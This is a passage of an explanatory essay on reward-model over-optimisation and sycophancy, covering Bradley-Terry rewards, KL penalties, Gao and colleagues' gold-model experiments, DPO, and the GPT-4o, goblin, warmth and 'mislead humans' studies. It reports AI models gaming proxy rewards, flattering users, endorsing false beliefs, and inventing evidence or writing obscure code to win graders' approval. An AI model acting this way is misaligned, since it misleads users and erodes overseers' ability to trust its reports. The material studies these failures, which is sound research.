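One objection to this fairly reassuring picture is that a pure predictor can still produce goal-directed behaviour, because so much training text records people pursuing goals. A model has to give high probability to strong moves to predict a chess game between strong players, and to persuasive lies to predict a swindler's letter. If the prompt is the opening of Bostrom's paperclip story, told by the machine, a good continuation will argue for making more paperclips.

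A model may still produce text meant to steer people, even though pretraining doesn't reward steering. The hope that models pick up decent aims from human writing is also weaker because that writing includes the work of swindlers. If developers connect the model to tools, a plan it writes for a character can turn into real actions.

But the character wants checkmate or money, not a low next-token loss. Its aim comes from the opening text and changes when that text does. The loss also rewards predicting the character's limits accurately, including the chess player's blunders and the swindler's failures of nerve. Simulated characters are therefore a reason to care which character later training brings out, but they aren't evidence that pretraining makes a model seek a low loss.

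### Predictions that come true because someone made them

A further objection is that predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a model forecasts that patients with a certain tumour will soon die, and doctors withhold treatment because of the forecast. The patients die, so the forecast looks accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) write that accurate prediction models can "yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies".

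Feedback of this kind removes the floor's protection. For example, savers might trust a forecaster enough to act on its estimate of whether a bank will collapse. A forecast of 10 per cent might keep them calm and prove right, with one such bank in ten collapsing, while a forecast of 99 per cent might start a panic and also prove right. Both forecasts would match the true frequencies, so the KL divergence would be zero either way. But the entropy would be 0.33 nats in the calm case and only 0.06 in the panic, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict. If the forecaster could choose between them to minimise its loss, it would forecast 99 per cent and cause the panic.

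Pretraining doesn't give a model an incentive to influence the text it predicts, because that text is fixed. Even if developers train a new model on web pages that an older model's output has influenced, those pages are fixed during each update, and the update doesn't reward the older model for having influenced them. The risk would be greater if developers rewarded a model for forecasts that people had already acted on.

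A model might still learn to favour self-fulfilling answers, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a way to check. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling it that they will ignore its answer. If the model tends to predict simple, predictable experiments only when told that researchers will follow its answer, it may be choosing predictions that it can make come true.

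The reply that "training objectives are still numbers" is therefore true of pretraining but proves little about it. Lower loss can make answers worse where most human text is wrong, which gives the training claim limited support at this stage. But the loss penalises extremes, and the model cannot improve its score by changing the text, so the loss does not support the motive claim, let alone the extremity claim. The reply is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the model's own output earns the score and the score may have no such floor to keep the model from going to extremes.

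## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

Training a chat model to score higher on a reward model usually improves its answers at first, but further training can eventually make them worse. Researchers have measured where the decline begins, at least in laboratory conditions.

### From comparisons to a score

Raters only mark which of two answers they prefer, so developers need a way to turn those choices into a number. The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

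P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being picked, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Developers train the reward model to give high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability. Next-token loss uses the same kind of penalty and has the same kind of floor. If raters pick A over B 60 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.41 points higher than B's, and a wider gap increases the loss.

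A reward model is trained to match raters' comparisons between answers. But raters see only a tiny share of the answers a chat model could write, so the comparisons provide little information about how to score the rest. If raters preferred the longer answer in most pairs, the reward model may give a very high score to a ten-page reply to a yes-or-no question, even though no rater ever saw a reply like that.

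### Reward minus a penalty

Developers then train the chat model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away from the starting model. The problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* later used to simplify training. If the starting model gives an answer y the probability π₀(y), the best possible trained model gives it

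π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the answers that the starting model might have given. Each extra β points of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7.

RLHF differs sharply from training a model to match data. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60 per cent of the time, and the starting model gives each equally often. A model that matched the raters would give A 60 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies A's odds by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the model gives A 98 per cent of the time. That is welcome if A is better, but if raters slightly preferred A because it flattered them, training has made the model give the flattering answer almost every time.

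The same arithmetic can make an answer common even if the starting model hardly ever gave it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with a good answer (true quality 0.9), a mediocre one (0.6) and a rare bad one (0.4). The reward model correctly scores the good answer above the mediocre one, but it scores the bad one highest because of an irrelevant feature. The table below adds invented reward scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 to the example.

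| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | under 1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Under light optimisation, the model mostly shifts from mediocre answers to good ones, and quality improves. As the penalty gets weaker, the model comes to give mostly the bad answer, and quality falls. The average reward keeps rising all the way down the table, so it doesn't reveal this decline.

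Next-token loss moves an overconfident model back towards the true frequencies. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model close to its starting point, which doesn't guarantee good answers, and developers choose the penalty's strength, β. For any β above zero, the optimal model still spreads its probability over more than one answer, so the RLHF objective is not the unlimited maximising of the paperclip story. But as β shrinks, the optimal model gets closer to always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if that score is a mistake.

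### The gold-model experiment

Testing whether real networks behave like this requires measuring how good the answers are at every level of optimisation, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion weights from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a chat model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

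They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers to a question and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the chat model's weights. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score:

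- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how fast the answers improve at first, and b describes how strongly that improvement fades and reverses. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, d does not need to be measured, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.25 (invented values). Best-of-n sampling then gives these results:

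| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 0.61 |

The proxy score keeps rising because the top score in a larger set of answers is higher. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress, but would generate 100,000 answers and end up with a worse one than the proxy would have picked from ten.

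Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the results continued much as the formula predicted. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data they used to choose it.

Best-of-n sampling also shows that over-optimisation can happen without changing the chat model's weights, so the model need not learn anything about the proxy or acquire a new aim. A program picks the response with the highest proxy score from a list, and once the list passes a certain length, the chosen responses get worse.

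Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain or harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that this distance, the KL divergence, is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Changes to the model's output that are unrelated to reward add to the divergence, while a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked far more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

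Over-optimisation did less damage when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. The size of the chat model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion weights started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models always exploit a given proxy more, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, both tiny by today's standards.

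With a KL penalty, the chat model reached a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty worked like stopping early, because training settled sooner, at a point that an unpenalised run would have passed through. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on the settings they used.

### Why the answers get worse

Random error in the proxy explains only part of these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, an answer two points above average on the proxy is, on average, only one point above average on the gold score. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, however far the search goes,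 so this kind of noise can slow the gains but not reverse them.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers may always be better within the ordinary range, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths longer is no longer always better. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

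The harm usually takes the form of padded, repetitive or oddly styled text. The formulas predict that the gold score falls without limit as d grows, but even a very low score describes a bad answer, not an action in the world. The experiment did not test whether a model would deceive its grader or interfere with it. Gao and colleagues write that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate a proxy, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are. The curves are therefore good evidence for the training claim but almost no evidence about the motive or extremity claims.

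Even as evidence for the training claim, the experiments by Gao and colleagues have a weakness, because the judge was synthetic. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the same caveat applies when the result is extended to deployed systems. The gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so they may have shared errors that people wouldn't make. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what raters mark and what they want, a second source of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The exact position of the peak is therefore specific to these models, and a developer could not assume it for a real product. The general shape has more support. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point to user studies of the effect as well as controlled experiments.

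On the rising part of the curve, moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy can improve a model a great deal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

### Training without a separate reward model

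One possible response to a faulty reward model is to do without one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular way to do this, called DPO. It rearranges the exact solution given above so that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant. The constant is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares them. Developers can then train the chat model directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

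Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When β allowed a lot of movement, the models typically did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves well when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score.

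Surprisingly, DPO can over-optimise even though it only fits a fixed set of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose raters have compared two answers twice and disagreed, and a third answer never appears in the data. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally probable. A model can achieve this by giving each of them half the time, or by making both equally improbable and nearly always giving the third. Next-token loss would rule out the second solution, because the first two answers occur in the data. A loss based on comparisons constrains only the relative probability of the answers in each pair, so probability can shift to answers outside the data.

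The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no sign of it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the chat model's size hardly mattered, because in these methods one network serves as both the chat model and the reward model. Larger reward models had also held up better in the earlier work. Penalising length did not solve the problem, and may have made it worse in some settings, so wordiness is only one of the faults that such training can amplify.

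Surveys interpret this evidence differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes the persistence of over-optimisation across RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection as a sign that training on proxies is structurally unstable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats a gap between proxy and target as something to measure in each case, since target performance can improve, stagnate or decline as the proxy score rises. The second interpretation fits the experiments better. Target performance declined under every broad type of method, but the size of the decline depended on the data, the model and the objective, and in at least one case there was hardly any.

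### When a small divergence is no protection

The KL penalty is based on the idea that a model which stays close to its starting point can't exploit the reward model very much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors, and specifically on whether its errors have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns.

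Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model overrates some worthless answers by a million points, and that the starting model writes such an answer once in a trillion attempts. If training raises that rate to once in 100,000 attempts, the average reward rises by 10 points, although the answers are no better. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.00015 nats, because the trained model behaves exactly as before nearly all the time, so the KL penalty is negligible.

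With a light tail, errors of that size would be vastly rarer. If their probability fell exponentially with size, to e^−1,000,000, raising it to one in 100,000 would increase the KL divergence by about 10 nats, and the penalty would work as intended.

"Catastrophic" here means that the model ends up no more useful than before training despite a huge reward, not that it does anything disastrous. The proof shows that such models exist and score well under the penalty, but not that training would find them.

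Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They also used a search program to construct inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. They could not search every possible text, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

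Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the answers. The reward models they tested look light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, because whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer also tends to make the answer bad.

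Even a reward model that is right on average can fail in this way. For example, it might score excellent and terrible answers exactly but make large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. These errors are light-tailed and cancel out, but a search for the highest scores will still mostly return middling answers the model has overrated. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

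Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it would work badly where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### How well the brakes work

The simplest response is to stop optimising early. In the worked example, a developer who stopped at 147 answers would have had the best possible result, but finding that peak requires the gold score. In pretraining, developers can easily check when to stop by using held-back text. The equivalent check in RLHF requires people to judge new answers from the model throughout training, and the differences may be too small to detect without a great many judgements. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) aims to use repeated human ratings to forecast the gain before optimisation starts, though only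 for small movements away from the starting model.

A rule for how far to go would also help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tie the limit to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant that depends on how well comparisons carry over between questions, further divergence brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The allowance therefore grows very slowly. A hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more nats.

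Aouad and colleagues tested the rule's prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that each proxy could deliver closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse, but for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well. If gains were proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only about 40 per cent. The team selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and they have yet to test the rule on human preferences or on a chat model in training.

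Collecting fresh labels is a more promising use of raters' time. Developers periodically pause training, ask people to compare the model's latest answers, and train a new reward model on the results. The new data then covers answers that had drifted outside the old data. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected gain from splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k equal stretches, with a new reward model for each. The gold score should rise by b × d × log k. With b at 0.25 and a distance of 10, for example, four stretches would add about 3.5 points to a score of 4.2. They did not run this experiment, and the formula assumes that a and b stay the same in each stretch. It also can't hold for ever-shorter stretches. The gain comes entirely from reducing the reversal, not from reducing ordinary noise in the scores.

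Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same comparisons, varying the random starting point and the order of the data. Suppose four of the five give an answer 0 and the fifth gives it 10, while all five give a plainer answer 1. Ranking by average score puts the first answer ahead, 2 to 1. Ranking by lowest score puts the plainer answer ahead, 1 to 0, and so does subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

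Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design but flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious method over-optimised, but simple averaging did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, using a group of reward models instead of one improved the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which also limited the gains.

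That makes the KL penalty more useful than the earlier experiment suggested, provided it is combined with a group of reward models. However, the chat model in these tests had only 1.4 billion weights, and five reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily share an error. If all five score long answers too highly, their scores agree and neither cautious method detects the error. Eisenstein and colleagues later concluded, in the title of a paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

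Together, these methods can delay the point at which answers start to get worse and make the decline smaller. A developer who uses several of them can reasonably expect better answers than one who only tracks the reward. But they all only reduce the mismatch between the reward model's scores and the raters' judgements. If the raters like flattery, fresh comparisons will teach the reward model to score flattery highly, and using five reward models won't fix this because all five will score it highly.

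## When the rewarded quality is warmth or approval

Developers can score today's models on how considerate they are, train for it, and overdo it. Warm answers are often helpful, and users tend to approve of help, so warmth and approval are both plausible proxies for helpfulness. They fail when the helpful answer is unwelcome, such as when a user is wrong about their medication or wants to hear that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

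### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

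The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the longer one, OpenAI scores each answer during reinforcement learning on several things, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and weights each score. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

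An invented example shows how little reweighting this might take. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can write a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 1 point higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 70 per cent of the weight, the frank reply leads by 0.25 points. If the two signals have equal weight and their scores stay the same, the flattering reply leads by 0.25. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes each reply equally often, this change takes the optimal trained model from being frank 92 per cent of the time to being flattering 92 per cent of the time.

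OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, combined to cause the sycophancy. The thumbs signal therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy it caused.

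The company had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, tracking ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who tried the new version. These users seemed to like it, but this was little reassurance because the test measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and both scores go up if users approve of flattery.

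The figures were favourable, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

An experiment published in *Science* in 2026 suggests that users' approval would often hide this kind of fault. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, reports that Stanford researchers ran tests with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again.

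### How a slight preference becomes common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward model makes sycophancy worse. They consider questions that reveal a user's false belief. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. Under heavier optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common even if correcting answers score higher on average.

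The size of the change also depends on how likely the model was to agree at the start. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than a correcting one, again with β at 0.1. A model that initially agrees with the false belief 20 per cent of the time would end up agreeing 65 per cent of the time, while one that starts at 1 per cent would rise only to 7 per cent. Knowing the subject well therefore partly protects a model, but it is most likely to start agreeing with a false belief when it is unsure, which is when the user most needs correcting.

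Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. This would not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

How much that is depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. When a question included someone's claim that a particular answer was right, even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards that answer, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. A good predictor of human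 text should do roughly this, since professors are right more often.

Backing down in conversation had a different origin. When a user simply objected, without giving a reason or another answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up answers they had been confident in about as often as answers they had been unsure of, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

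Developers fine-tuned some of the later versions only on example answers, so a score based on preferences can't be the only cause. The examples themselves may have contained sycophantic replies, perhaps because another chat model had drafted them. Something similar happened at OpenAI with a much odder habit.

### Goblins from a playful persona

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. For this personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful mentor who would undercut pretension, and rewarded it in training for playing the part.

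The company compared answers to the same task with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. That percentage measures how widespread the preference was, not how large. The effect was easy for users to see, as Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, it therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

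Still, a third of the mentions came from responses without the persona. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy instructions. An update changes weights that the model uses for all its answers, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in another.

Reusing the model's answers could then spread the habit further. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which made goblins even more likely to appear. If one example answer in a hundred mentions a goblin, the model learns to mention one about that often, even if developers have already removed the original reward.

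OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It withdrew the Nerdy persona in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy persona, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to discourage these mentions.

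A stray goblin in an answer does very little harm, but the case shows a reward for one quality reinforcing another that happened to accompany it. This is easy to see because OpenAI clearly didn't want goblins, whereas people can disagree about how much encouragement a good assistant should offer. The goblins also spread to answers that earned no such reward, which looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a score.

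### Training for warmth alone

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so we can't tell from that episode what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of warmth separately in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be warmer, with more empathy and informality, while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four openly available models, the smallest with 8 billion weights, on the rewritten responses.

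Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". The models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. The researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes, testing both on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

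The original models' error rates on these tasks ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tasks, by between 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine. The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
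| Sadness | 11.9 |
| An incorrect belief | 11.0 |
| An incorrect belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The article's abstract gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average on plain questions was 7.43 percentage points. That is still about 60 per cent more errors than the original rate, on average. The increase when users were sad is the most worrying result, because people may particularly want a warm chatbot when they are distressed.

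The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives an example of these errors. A user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and said they thought he had. The original model answered no and explained that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history, then told them that many people believed Hitler had escaped and that declassified American documents supported the idea.

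Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth was really responsible:

- On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A general loss of ability or of safeguards is therefore an unlikely explanation.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained more errors, but allowing for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points.
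- The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did roughly as well as the originals or better, so the errors did not come from fine-tuning as such.
- Simply instructing three of the models to be warm produced similar errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

It is surprising that the models became less accurate, because the training examples were meant to stay factually accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and candour often conflict in human conversation. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to stay on good terms. A model trained on human writing may learn these evasions along with the friendly wording.

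This experiment trained models only to imitate warm examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so there was no grader whose approval they could have learned to seek. It shows that increasing warmth can reduce accuracy, but not how much warmth a reward model would produce or when accuracy would start to fall. The effect isn't inevitable. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

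### Convincing the people who grade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to persuade their graders to accept wrong answers, which is worse than flattery. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the stories, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences, and rewarded the other model when its programs passed two simple tests. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program.

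People approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
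| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that could still pass the judges' few tests.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind the experiment. The code cut the stories so short that in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good, and a model that couldn't find the right answer had little else to learn.

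Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment that used general chat preferences, but with a newer model and with the full text given to both networks. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had hardly changed in the original set-up. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original pattern. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human judges.

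Wen's team replied on LessWrong, where a version of the critique appears as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that people with little time can't check a long document either. The point about graders is reasonable, since many real graders judge answers they can't verify, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The experiment is best understood as showing what RLHF can do when neither the model nor its grader has the facts, not what it normally does. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions.

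Together with the GPT-4o and goblin episodes, this is good evidence for the training claim, but it is little evidence for or against the motive claim. In Wen's study, the model's faulty programs passed tests that it had never seen. That looks like the work of a model that anticipates its grader, but ordinary selection could have produced the same result, because training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests and the judges mostly wrote simple tests. None of these researchers changed what a model believed about its grader to see whether its behaviour changed too.

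### Caught and corrected

However, OpenAI caught both of its mistakes. It withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days and eventually traced the goblins to a particular reward. The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* adds that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026. Developers can reverse a bad update, and these examples don't suggest that over-optimised warmth resists correction.

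The training score revealed neither problem. The change in GPT-4o was large and sudden, but OpenAI recognised it only after releasing the update to the public. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, yet about four months passed between the first investigation and the removal of the persona. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins had to ask for the word to be included in that first investigation. Ibrahim and colleagues had answer keys and knew to test the models on users with false beliefs. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have missed most of the damage.

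A gradual increase in flattery is hard to notice because it has no single telltale word and each version of the model seems normal beside the one before. Examining the network's internal activity may not help either. One kind of probe, a small program that reads this activity, had detected deliberately planted faults in code almost perfectly. But when Wen and colleagues tried it on the model they had trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

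Developers now measure sycophancy directly, and some of the results are encouraging. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's automated audit scores models from 1 to 10 for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, with lower scores being better. Across about 4,000 investigations of each model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77. However, these scores come from the developer's own test, and an average can hide rare but serious cases.

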